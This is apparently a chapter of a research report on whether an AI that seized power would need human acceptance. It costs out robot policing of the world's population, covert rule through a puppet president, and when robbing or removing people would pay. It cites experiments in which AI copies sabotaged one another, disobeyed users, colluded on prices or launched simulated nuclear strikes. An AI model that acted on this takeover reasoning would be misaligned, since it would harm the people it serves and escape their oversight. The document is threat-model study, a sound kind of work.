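AI companies' response to the midterms suggests they think they can buy legitimacy. Two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to cover its own power bills and post financial guarantees, according to Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*. Ruddock writes that during the campaign, political groups friendly to the industry spent millions on candidates and advertising and had little to show for it. Covering power costs may work better than advertising, since it addresses one of the public's actual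 complaints.

These voters had leverage because governments enforce the results. Meta cannot build in Piqua if the city forbids it, however many chips it owns. An AI acting through a company would face the same obstacle as long as it needed to look law-abiding. An AI that had taken over openly could ignore a zoning rule, but in 2026 it would still need electricians willing to wire the building.

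## The cost and speed of controlling a population by force

An AI that no longer needed electricians could ignore a town's zoning rule and send machines to wire the data centre. Some townspeople would still object, and a few might try to burn it down. The AI could post guards or try to get people to accept the building. Guarding it would take resources, so even an AI strong enough to coerce everyone might prefer acceptance if it took fewer resources or came sooner. This second reply to the automation argument depends on how much time and resources each option takes, and machines would change those amounts.

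### What willing obedience saves

Much of the evidence comes from taxation, where taxpayers' reluctance costs a government money. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Levi compared how rulers raised revenue in republican Rome, medieval France and England, eighteenth-century Britain and modern Australia. Britain introduced its first income tax only after people became convinced that the money would reach the treasury and not the collectors' pockets. In Australia in the 1970s, workers whose employers withheld tax from their pay protested against a system that let the well-off evade it.

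When evasion spreads, a government has to spend more on finding and stopping it, as *Voluntary Tax Compliance* points out. Levi and Scholz (2003) suggest that people's willingness to pay depends on others paying too. If so, an evader costs the government more than his own unpaid tax, because his honest neighbours become less willing to pay theirs.

Levi and colleagues describe what can happen when people think a tax is unfair. In Renshou County in Sichuan, China, local officials kept collecting illegal road-building levies after the central government had warned them to stop. People rioted in 1993, and the government had to send in armed police to arrest the leaders. In 2000 it approved replacing such fees with formal taxes.

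Levi and her co-authors used a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. Interviewers asked whether the tax department always has the right to make people pay, with similar questions about the police and the courts. People who thought the government treated citizens and their own ethnic group fairly were about 8 percentage points more likely to accept these powers than people who thought it treated neither fairly. People who thought officials were honest and likely to punish offenders were about 17 points more likely to accept them than people who thought officials were corrupt and lax.

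The 17-point difference counts against the view that legitimacy is purely a substitute for force. People were more willing to accept the tax department's authority if they expected it to catch evaders, including top officials. A ruler with excellent surveillance might therefore gain some legitimacy just by enforcing the rules on everyone.

Surveillance can also produce much of the compliance that legitimacy would. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans fail to report about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers report to the agency and withhold tax from, but about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports. Wage earners' and self-employed people's opinions of the government probably don't differ enough to explain that gap. An AI that could see every payment would make all income as hard to hide as wages.

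The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people obey everyday laws. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in spring 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke laws against things like speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to get caught, whether they thought the behaviour was wrong, and what they thought of the police and courts. Tyler reports in *Obeying the Law in America* that both legitimacy and morality influenced whether people complied. Fear of getting caught explained less. But people were reporting their own offences, most of which were minor, and their reasons for obeying the speed limit may be a poor guide to how people would behave under a ruler they hated.

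A ruler who relies on threats may also come to need more of them. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that regulating people by threat can undermine people's own commitment to rules and authorities. Someone who used to pay his fare because he thought he should may start to pay only when he sees an inspector.

Levi and her co-authors argue that governments without legitimacy have to spend more on watching and punishing people, but they do not measure the spending. The closest thing to a cost estimate comes from figures on soldiers.

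### How many enforcers a population needs

Military planners have had to estimate how many troops it takes to keep order in a country that may not want them. Quinlivan (1995) argued in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* that the number depends on the size of the population and hardly at all on the number of rebels, because troops have to protect people and cut off help to the rebels wherever people live. Quinlivan, a mathematician at the research organisation RAND, counted soldiers and police together. The United States had about 2.3 police officers for every 1,000 people, as did the American force that policed part of occupied Germany after 1945. India had 5.7 soldiers and police per 1,000 people in Punjab during a Sikh insurgency. Britain had about 20 in Malaya in the 1950s, and again in Northern Ireland.

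Planners turned 20 troops per 1,000 people into a rule of thumb. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan later used it to estimate that stabilising Iraq's 25 million people would take 500,000 foreign troops. In his original article, he set no such rule and called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive".

In *Boots on the Ground*, a study for the US Army, McGrath (2006) considers 20 per 1,000 inhabitants too high. He averaged the peak strength of the forces in a set of successful operations and got 10.76 per 1,000, with a range from about 5 in occupied Japan to 21 in Kosovo. He left out local police and troops. Quinlivan had included them in Malaya, where they made up nearly two thirds of the total, but McGrath complains that Quinlivan left them out in later work. Because McGrath looked only at successes, his average cannot show whether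 fewer troops would have failed.

Larger statistical comparisons differ on whether troop numbers affect the outcome of an insurgency. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) lists three studies that found some relationship between troop density and outcome and three that found none. In one regression, a force of 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants has an even chance of success and a force of 40 has a 75 per cent chance, so extra troops seem to bring diminishing returns even where researchers find an effect.

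Twenty soldiers and police per 1,000 people might be too few for an AI that nobody accepted, because Britain needed that many in Northern Ireland and Malaya even with a great deal of local support. Most people in Northern Ireland were Protestants who wanted British rule. If the 32,000 soldiers and police were there mainly to control the Catholic minority, there were about 50 for every 1,000 Catholics. In Malaya, the rebels came mostly from the ethnic Chinese minority, and tens of thousands of local people joined the police.

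*Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* compares past campaigns and finds that foreign armies needed fewer troops per inhabitant when they tried to win people over than when they relied on coercion. Occupied Japan is weaker evidence that acceptance reduces the force needed. The emperor told his subjects to accept the surrender, and the Americans governed through Japanese officials whom people already obeyed. But occupied Germany also needed few policemen, and it had no emperor to tell people to cooperate. Both countries had just lost a devastating war, which may explain why so little force was needed better than legitimacy does.

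Dictatorships that watch everyone have needed enormous staffs. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 180,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 16 million. That is about 17 for every 1,000 people, not counting the ordinary police and the army. The government still fell. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces waiting for them did not shoot. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government lacked people prepared to order or carry out a massacre. Software could now do much of the informers' work, and armed machines might not hesitate as those men did.

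Extreme brutality can make up for small numbers. Leopold's Force Publique probably never had more than 2 men for every 1,000 people in the Congo, though company guards added to that number. Leopold wanted only the Congo's produce, while British planners in Malaya wanted a functioning country with a loyal population. The ratio of troops to population is therefore only a rough guide to how much force a ruler needs, which also depends on what he wants and what he is willing to do.

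### One robot for every fifty people

At twenty enforcers per 1,000 people, a world of 8 billion would require 160 million machines. If they ran continuously, they would work about 1.4 trillion hours a year.

Forethought takes its figure of $18 an hour for running a humanoid robot from *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025). A $100,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about $4 an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, electricity adds 3 cents, and in January 2025 the computing might have cost another $10. Todd expects mass production to bring the price of a robot down to $10,000 or less and the total cost below $1 an hour.

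At $18 an hour, the world's 160 million machines would cost about $25 trillion a year, or about a fifth of world output of around $120 trillion. Few rulers could spend that much on policing for long. At $1 an hour, the machines would cost $1.4 trillion a year, just over 1 per cent of world output and about half of what governments spent on their armed forces in 2024.

The $18 figure is out of date. Todd assumes computing costs fall about threefold every year, which would bring the total down to about $9 an hour by now and the yearly bill to about $12 trillion. But the hardware may cost more than he thought. The Robot Report, a trade publication, cites a leading developer who puts the cost of a humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000 each, the yearly bill would be about $34 trillion.

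The number of machines needed is even less certain than their price. Unlike soldiers, robots don't need sleep or leave, so they could work nearly all the time. 47 million robots could work as many hours as 160 million soldiers working 50 hours a week.

| Assumption | Machines | Yearly cost at $18 an hour | Yearly cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per 1,000 people | 320 million | $50 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
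| 20 per 1,000 | 160 million | $25 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 10.76 per 1,000 | 86 million | $14 trillion | $750 billion |
| 20 soldiers per 1,000, replaced by robots that don't rest | 47 million | $7.5 trillion | $420 billion |
| 2.3 per 1,000, like American police | 18 million | $2.9 trillion | $160 billion |
| 0.5 per 1,000, with constant surveillance | 4 million | $630 billion | $35 billion |

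The last row assumes that an AI which always knew where trouble was starting could send a few machines there and keep none anywhere else. Nobody has tested this, and the costs in that row leave out surveillance, which could be the most expensive part. Todd's figure of $10 an hour for computing is roughly what OpenAI's most expensive model cost to follow events on video in January 2025. Watching each of 8 billion people this way around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, nearly six times world output. If the price fell by two-thirds every year, the annual cost would be about $1 trillion in 2031.

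A ruler could get much of the benefit sooner by using cheap software to pick out the few people worth watching closely. But he would miss any plot the software failed to detect.

Humanoid robots may also be the wrong machines to base the estimates on. A camera on a pole or a small drone costs far less and could do some of the work, while clearing a barricade might take something larger and more expensive. The estimates suggest that cost alone would stop very few rulers once robots were as cheap as Todd expects. Until then, force would be expensive enough to make a ruler seriously consider the alternative.

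### How long the machines would take to build

Factories that made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled their output every year would have made 160 million by the end of the fourteenth. If each robot lasted three years, as Todd assumes, replacing worn-out ones would delay the full force by only a month or two. After that, maintaining it would take about 53 million new robots a year.

Todd roughly estimated that manufacturers were making 10,000 humanoid robots a year in early 2025, and output has since been doubling about every six months. At that pace, they would have built 160 million some time in 2032. It would take longer under Denain and Rivière's forecast, which assumes a jump in demand and puts output at 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. If each robot lasts three years, making 10 million a year can sustain a force of only 30 million, so output would have to keep growing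 to support 160 million. At 10 million a year, building the 4 million robots needed for the smallest force in the table might take less than a year.

Todd also describes a faster route, which is to convert car factories to make robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and each weighs almost 20 times as much as a robot. If the converted factories produced half as much weight in robots as they had in cars, they could make close to a billion robots a year, and Todd thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. He compares this with the Second World War, when carmakers switched to planes and tanks within a few years. But he isn't sure how feasible it would be, and notes that a shortage of a single part, such as a sensor, could delay production. If car factories could not make robots, he expects the build-up to take much longer, though he guesses that superintelligent AI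 could make it 2 to 10 times faster than past industrial growth.

An AI that acted through an accepted government would have that government's police from the first day. Persuading people that the AI itself had a right to rule might well take longer than building the robots. Relying on the existing government's legitimacy would therefore save the most time, but only until the robots were ready.

### Automated enforcement in late 2026

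At the end of 2026, no government could police a country without police officers. Machines do a larger share of surveillance than of policing, and armies have automated more than police forces have.

Armies already have drones and missiles that can operate on their own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also describes command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes to soldiers how to find and attack a target. The US Department of Defense is building a network to collect information from all its forces and allies and help commanders decide faster. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department develop a framework for measuring its progress on the network. This suggests the department could not easily tell how much progress it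 had made. In Ukraine, drones were causing most of the casualties by 2025, but people still flew nearly all of the drones.

It is also uncertain whether armed AI would obey orders. Fujimoto and Benz report an experiment in which researchers put 12 language models in simulated crises, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and a simulated crisis is very different from service in a real army. But a ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI because they might disobey would want better evidence that the AI would obey.

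The Chinese region of Xinjiang is the best-known case of mass digital surveillance. From about 2016 the authorities there combined cameras, checkpoints, phone searches and a database that flagged residents as suspicious. They still needed many police to question the people the software flagged. In about a year the regional government advertised some 90,000 police and security jobs, nearly 4 for every 1,000 inhabitants, and many of the recruits staffed thousands of small new police stations. The government wanted to change how people lived and prayed, which takes far more staff than stopping a riot, and it had no robots that could visit people's homes.

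Machines are therefore best at the two extremes of enforcement, following people all day and killing them. Arresting someone unhurt, searching their flat or getting them to go back to work still takes people. This limits how a ruler could use force with today's machines, and the limit matters more to some rulers than to others.

### What the ruler wants from people

A ruler may want people to work for it, to stay out of its way, or to be gone. Acceptance saves the most when the ruler wants their work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a phase like the one Cotra and Lee discussed, in which AI directs people's physical work before robots can do it. Tracking everyone in real time would make supervision much cheaper than it was for Leopold, but forced labour may also reduce output. Workers earn roughly half of the world's income. If frightened people produced a tenth less than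 willing ones, and output fell in proportion to labour's share, the loss would be about $6 trillion a year. That is more than four times the cost of 160 million robots at $1 an hour, and cheaper guards would not reduce it. Good wages might recover much of the loss even if nobody believed that the AI had a right to rule, but the AI would still have good reason to avoid making workers hate it.

If the ruler only wants people not to interfere, it loses nothing when they work badly, but it still has to pay for guards and repair any damage. If acceptance let it police people at the American ratio of 2.3 per 1,000 instead of 20, it would save about 155 machine-hours per person per year. At $18 an hour, that is worth about $2,800 per person, which would pay for a good deal of health care in a poor country. At $1 an hour it is worth $155, and at the 20 cents that Todd thinks plausible in the long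 run, $31. A ruler interested only in saving on guards would not spend more than it saved on winning acceptance, whether through pensions or honest elections.

Even those sums may be too high. Quinlivan's forces had to grow with the population because they protected people as well as controlling them. An AI that cared only about its own mines and power stations could guard those and leave the cities to themselves. Acceptance is also an unreliable defence against rare attackers. If 99 per cent of people accepted the AI's rule, 80 million would not, and it might take only a few of them to find a flaw in its software or build a rival AI in secret. An AI worried about that would keep up its surveillance however popular it was, so popularity would save it less.

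If the ruler wants to get rid of people, their belief in its right to rule may not reduce the time or force it needs. Lipsitz and Kritzer had in mind such cases, where a conqueror wants land but not the people on it. Only an AI that could run without human workers could pursue that aim without undermining itself. Hardly anyone accepts that a ruler has a right to get rid of them. People who trust a government may obey an order to leave their homes, so acceptance could help at first, but a lie about where they were going would work just as well, and the ruler would need neither once people could no longer resist.

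The cost of force does not always lead a ruler to seek acceptance. Controlling a population costs money every year as long as the people remain, while the cost of removing them eventually ends. A ruler that neither needed people nor cared about them might respond to a large policing bill by wanting fewer people to police. The expense of using force protects people only if the ruler has some other reason to want them around, such as their work or some concern for their welfare.

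That concern might not need to be very strong. In an economy ten times the size of today's, $1.4 trillion would be about 0.1 per cent of output. An AI that cared about people only slightly could easily afford to let them live and keep them under guard, without ever asking for their approval.

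## Whether other AIs and rival powers would make legitimacy useful

An AI that kept everyone under guard would depend on the machines guarding them. If those machines were all copies of itself, it would probably not have to win them over, and the fourth premise of the automation argument would hold. But it might also have to deal with AIs it had not made and governments it did not control. If they had something it needed, legitimacy could be useful to it long after it stopped needing human workers.

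### Copies as guards

Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined people who cared about everyone else's interests as much as their own. He thought they would have no use for property or promises, because nobody needs a promise from someone who already wants to help him. Copies of an AI that all wanted as many paperclips as possible to exist might be in the same position, and none would need to believe that another had a right to command it.

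However, some goals refer to whoever holds them. Two copies of an AI that each want to keep running want different things if only one computer is left. An AI could also create conflicts among its copies just by giving them different jobs.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first, and they quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised their code as another agent's. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With two older models, most runs ended by force or without a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only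 after one copy had locked the others out.

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to hold a contest over which language performed best. The losers then gave up the program, even though their users had told them to do something else. This comes closer to legitimacy than anything else in the experiment, because the losers accepted the winner's claim after a procedure they had all agreed to. One copy called the contest its best path to "a legitimate cutover", while looking for a measure that would favour its own language.

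An AI whose copies came into conflict like this would face Hume's problem of the sultan and his mamluks again, and might need a procedure that the copies thought fair. But Anthropic's researchers had made the conflict unavoidable by giving the copies incompatible tasks, and a ruling AI could give its copies compatible ones. Unlike a king with his guards, it could also replace its copies with fresh ones if they drifted apart after years of separate experience.

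The legal theorist Scott Veitch doubts that any state can rely on machines. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he argues that authoritarian states depend on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which AI agents can only simulate. A state also cannot punish an AI agent that turns against it.

A ruler may not need loyalty in this sense. A drone that fires whenever ordered is as useful to him as a devoted soldier, whether or not it feels any loyalty. The point about punishment is stronger, because a ruler whose AI stops obeying may have no other way to make it obey. But the ruler's legitimacy would not help him if the AI were as indifferent to reasons as Veitch thinks. An AI with goals also has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that courts could fine an AI that owned property or ban it from some kinds of business.

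### How teams of AI agents behave now

Agents that share a goal will not necessarily act like one agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) set up teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. Each team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

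Programs written by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by one such agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so better models did not consistently make better or worse teams.

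Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix it when they saw that it would miss dying patients. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage, but they explained the news results less well. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down what a safe system had to do.

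Every agent in these teams had the same goal, so the experiment tested responsibility, not loyalty. It suggests that an AI ruler would have to assign jobs carefully, but a manager can appoint a safety lead without convincing anyone of its right to rule.

The finding may even help a ruler whose AI agents would refuse to organise a coup, because an agent might still do one small part of it without checking what the whole was for. Anthropic's request that Claude refuse to be one of the "many hands" in a coup can work only if each agent notices what it is helping to do. In another of Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to get around sanctions or manipulate opinion before an election. An AI judge rated proposals by teams running on Opus 4.1 as less ethical than those by a single agent. The gap was smaller for most of the other models.

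Agents can also get in one another's way because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with the same information tended to choose the same service and left capacity unused. They did better when each received a different number to base its choice on. Such agents need something like a rota to spread out their choices, but it hardly matters who draws it up.

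Agents that work for different people are a better test of whether rivals need rules. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave four to sixteen researchers an agent each to run their jobs overnight on a shared budget too small for all the jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while one Opus 5 agent acting for everybody achieved 64 per cent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night, while Opus 5 agents never did.

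Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. But in a similar test, where agents had to get their users' software fixes approved before a release, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one.

Rules didn't always work, though. Agents sharing a food order or a holiday booking kept overriding one another despite written house rules against it. Changing the software so that an agent could not check out until it had read its messages helped more. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5 teams that had failed to honour a user's request, 73 per cent succeeded with this change and 46 per cent without it.

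None of these agents was trying to rule, and none stood to gain much by overthrowing a leader. They probably followed leaders because training had taught them to follow instructions, which resembles what Weber called discipline more than it resembles legitimacy. The experiments give stronger evidence that separate agents benefit from common rules than that they care who has the right to make those rules.

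### How a property line prevents a fight

Powerful AIs with different goals might want common rules because fighting destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein give an example with two sides competing for all the available resources. A war would destroy 20 per cent of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each would therefore get 40 per cent on average by fighting, and both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that.

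Many divisions would do so, and the two sides could still fight over which to choose. Suppose that two AIs, A and B, divide 100 units of resources, and existing property law gives A 55 and B 45. B can accept this division or claim ten more units. A can defend those ten units or give them up. If B claims them and A defends them, they go to war. If A gives them up and B doesn't claim them, nobody uses them.

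| | B keeps to the line | B claims ten more |
|---|---|---|
| A defends the line | A 55, B 45 | A 40, B 40 |
| A gives up ten | A 45, B 45 | A 45, B 55 |

If B expects A to defend the line, B should keep to it, because 45 is better than 40. If A expects B to keep to it, A should defend it, because 55 is better than 45. The existing line is therefore stable. But a new line ten units further into A's territory would also be stable if both expected A to give way. Both AIs already know where the existing line is, which makes it a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to.

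Without a focal point, each AI would have to guess what the other would do. It should take the aggressive option if it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to do the same. If both are exactly two-thirds likely to be aggressive, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. They then go to war four times in nine, and each gets 45 units on average. With an accepted line, A gets ten units more than this and B gets no less.

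Neither AI has to think the property line is fair. B may believe that A stole everything it has and still keep to the line to avoid a war. The peace depends on what each expects the other to do, so A can benefit from the line even if it has no legitimacy in B's eyes. Legitimacy could still make the line safer. If B thought it had a duty to respect the line, it would be less tempted to test it whenever A looked weak, and A could put fewer resources into guarding it.

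AI agents can already find focal points in simple markets. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete to sell goods that cost them all the same amount. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no way to talk matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Their customers would have gained from competition, so the experiment also illustrates how AIs could avoid conflict with one another at someone else's expense.

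### The case that AIs would keep human law

Human law is an obvious focal point for AIs, because it already settles who owns what and they will have read a lot about it. If they continued to follow it, people might keep their property. *Prefer law to values*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, compares people in a world of far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer, so he mostly wants the locals to respect his property. If robots used the same law with people as among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

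In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the writer Guive Assadi agrees with the interviewer's description of a similar future, in which AIs spend a few decades working alongside people and become part of the human property system. Later the AIs do almost all the work, and people live on income from land and companies. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that even an AI that cared only about paperclips might accept this. It could earn money and buy paperclips, or start a revolution and perhaps lose everything. If there were many AIs and none could win alone, earning money would probably get it more paperclips.

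Salib and Goldstein think present law makes peace between humans and AIs harder to reach. An AI is its company's property, and the company will want to switch it off or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect it to strike have a reason to switch it off sooner.

They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. For example, suppose each side gets 5 if both keep the peace and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 6 and the other side gets nothing. Attacking then raises a side's payoff from 5 to 6 if its opponent is peaceful and from 0 to 2 if its opponent attacks.

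Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think a right not to be switched off would do less, because it would benefit the AI only at people's expense, and the AI could not trust people to keep honouring it. Trade benefits both sides. If it raised the value of peace from 5 to 10, attacking a peaceful opponent would no longer be the better choice. Each side should then keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so, and attack if it thinks the chance is lower. Each side therefore needs some sign of what the other intends, and Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights could be one.

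Some scholars of international relations would object that states obey international law only when it suits them, because nobody can make them obey, and that AIs might treat human law the same way. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, judges and police officers do not live in anarchy, and the law affects what they do. Their reply is convincing while people run the courts and the police, but much less so once machines have replaced them.

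Trade also has to stay worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could gain from hiring people even if it did every job better than them. If it were short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips for more valuable work. If it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it might do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. An AI that could defeat everyone with almost no losses would also have little reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves, since an AI that could coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer need to cooperate with people.

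*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) and the computers they run on. It argues that these rights would protect AIs from one another as well as from people, and so keep any one AI from trying to dominate the rest. But a property right protects its owner only if someone can enforce it, so these rights would do least to restrain the AI most able to take over.

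### A city owned by mice

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think that AIs could keep the peace among themselves and still take everything people own. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book about the dangers of AI, describes an imaginary city whose laws put mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. They own most of the property, and the humans have to use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the real power, because the original arrangement is too far from the actual balance of power to last, though nobody could say when or how the change would happen.

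The example of A and B supports their prediction. A division of property lasts only if each side gets at least as much as it could expect from a war. If the law had given A 70 units and B 30, B would have done better to go to war, where it could expect 40. Now suppose that people own half of everything, but an AI would beat them 99 times in 100 in a war that destroyed only 2 per cent of resources. The AI could expect about 97 per cent from fighting, so if nothing else held it back, it would attack unless people let it have at least that much.

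The comparison with mice is partly unfair because people, unlike mice, can understand an offer, sign a contract or threaten to burn down a warehouse. People would also have written the laws and built the institutions in which the AIs first learned to trade.

Hume's version of the argument avoids this weakness. He imagined creatures who could reason but were so much weaker than us that they could never resist or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Ivana Zagorac calls the passage controversial and connects it with Hume's idea that justice requires a rough equality of power.

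Hume thought that people keep rules of justice because the rules are useful to them, and a ruler gains little from a rule that protects people who can neither help nor harm it. Many readers will reject this as an account of what we owe the weak, but they could still accept it as a prediction of how a ruler would act.

Hume's creatures would at least have their masters' compassion, but an AI might feel none for people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a majority could already take a smaller group's property but usually doesn't. People may be safe among AIs if the reasons for this restraint would apply to any agent, but AIs may not share it if it comes from human traits such as empathy and conformism. Compassion has often failed among humans, too. Hume wrote that Europeans, thinking themselves far superior to the native peoples of America, threw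 off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that there will be several powerful AIs. One AI might get so far ahead that it controls the world alone, or several might build a single successor to pursue a mixture of their goals. In either case, AIs would not need property rights to keep the peace with one another, so people could not benefit from them.

### Whether leaving people out would be costly

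If there were several AIs, robbing people might make the AIs afraid of one another. Assadi argues that each would wonder whether it would be robbed next, and would have less reason to work and invest. He compares people's position with Alaska's. Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property, and the other 49 states could change the law and take it, but they don't.

Alaska is a reassuring example partly because Alaskans are much like other Americans. If Congress could seize Alaska, Texans might well worry that Texas would be next. When the line between insiders and outsiders is clearer, seizing the outsiders' property need not frighten the insiders. White Americans had secure property and enforceable contracts for generations while the law let them own black people. The line between AIs and humans could be at least as clear. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody who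 sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he will steal from his neighbours.

The risk might still deter AIs if they had little to gain. Suppose people owned 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and seizing it carried a 5 per cent chance of a war among the AIs that would destroy 20 per cent of everything. The expected loss would be 1 per cent, as much as the AIs stood to gain. People might therefore be safer with a small share of the world's wealth than with a large one.

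AIs might reduce the risk of war with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest they could inspect one another's minds to check that they were trustworthy, or redesign themselves to make this easier. People could not take part in agreements based on these checks because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. If AIs were almost certain that robbing people would not lead to AIs robbing one another, even 1 per cent of the world's wealth would be worth taking. AIs cannot yet check one another this reliably. Anthropic observes that today's agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, so for now they may need human institutions more than people need theirs.

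Human property might also be hard to separate from AI property. If people and AIs owned shares in the same chip factory, cancelling the people's shares would at least disrupt the company. But AIs that agreed on a date could probably cancel every human's shares at once and leave the factory running.

People would be harder to leave out if some of the AIs sided with them. Hume wrote that men acting together were strong enough to deny women all property, but that women could usually "break the confederacy" because individual men were attached to them. An AI that cared about people, or worked for human owners it would not betray, might defend people in the same way. If such AIs held a fifth of the world's military power, other AIs might have to fight them to rob people. The risk of that fight is a better reason to expect restraint than the fear of becoming the next victim, but it depends on developers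 giving some powerful AIs the right values.

### An AI that may become the weaker party

The strongest AI one year may be overtaken the next. If it robs people because they are weak, a stronger AI may later do the same to it. The first AI might therefore support a rule that protects the weak, much as workers pay for today's pensions and hope that later workers will pay for theirs.

Suppose that taking everything people owned would increase an AI's wealth by 1 per cent, and that there is an even chance that a stronger AI will overtake it and be able to take everything it has. If sparing people made the stronger AI ten percentage points less likely to take that wealth, the first AI would save 5 per cent of its wealth on average, and restraint would pay. If the reduction were only one point, it would save half a per cent, and robbery would pay better.

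The smaller effect seems more realistic. The stronger AI would gain nothing by rewarding its predecessor for being kind to people. It would follow the rule only if it also expected to meet something stronger, so the rule would fail with the first AI that expected to remain the strongest. AIs could also choose a narrower rule that protected outdated AIs but not people.

An AI that feared its successors could try to stop anyone from building them, or make sure that they shared its goals. Either would protect it better than setting a good example. The argument for setting an example is strongest if AI is improving quickly and no AI controls who builds the next one. Even then, the AI has to think that its successors will see people and outdated AIs as similar cases.

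### What recognition by rival states would be worth

An AI might control one country while people or other AIs governed the rest. Hume thought that rules of justice spread from families to societies, and then between societies, as people found it useful to deal with one another. He also thought that a nation should stop observing the laws of war if its enemy ignored them. An AI that broke every treaty could therefore expect other powers to stop keeping their promises to it.

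Suppose an AI replaced Velland's president and its machines did all the island's work, but it still imported chips. If other governments recognised it, it could sign treaties, keep money in foreign banks and sue a supplier that cheated it. If they didn't, it might lose access to money that Velland already had. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves.

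Recognition matters less to a state that has something others want. Few governments recognise Taiwan, but its factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and countries that don't recognise it still buy them. An AI that sold cures for cancer could probably find customers whatever its diplomatic status. If it could make its own chips and defend its borders, recognition would mainly help it avoid border wars. If it could defeat every other state with little loss, it would not need recognition for that purpose either.

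An AI could get most of these benefits by leaving Velland's president in office and ruling through him. Other governments would continue to recognise Velland, perhaps without knowing who was in charge.

If the AI ruled openly, foreign governments might ask whether the islanders accepted it. Some might demand an election before selling it chips. The islanders' opinion would then matter again, through something like Galtung's chain of nonviolence, for as long as the AI needed the chips and the sellers kept to their demand. But governments often recognise whoever controls a territory. Foreign powers recognised King Leopold's claim to the Congo, for example, without asking the people who lived there.

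## Which takeover scenarios depend on human acceptance

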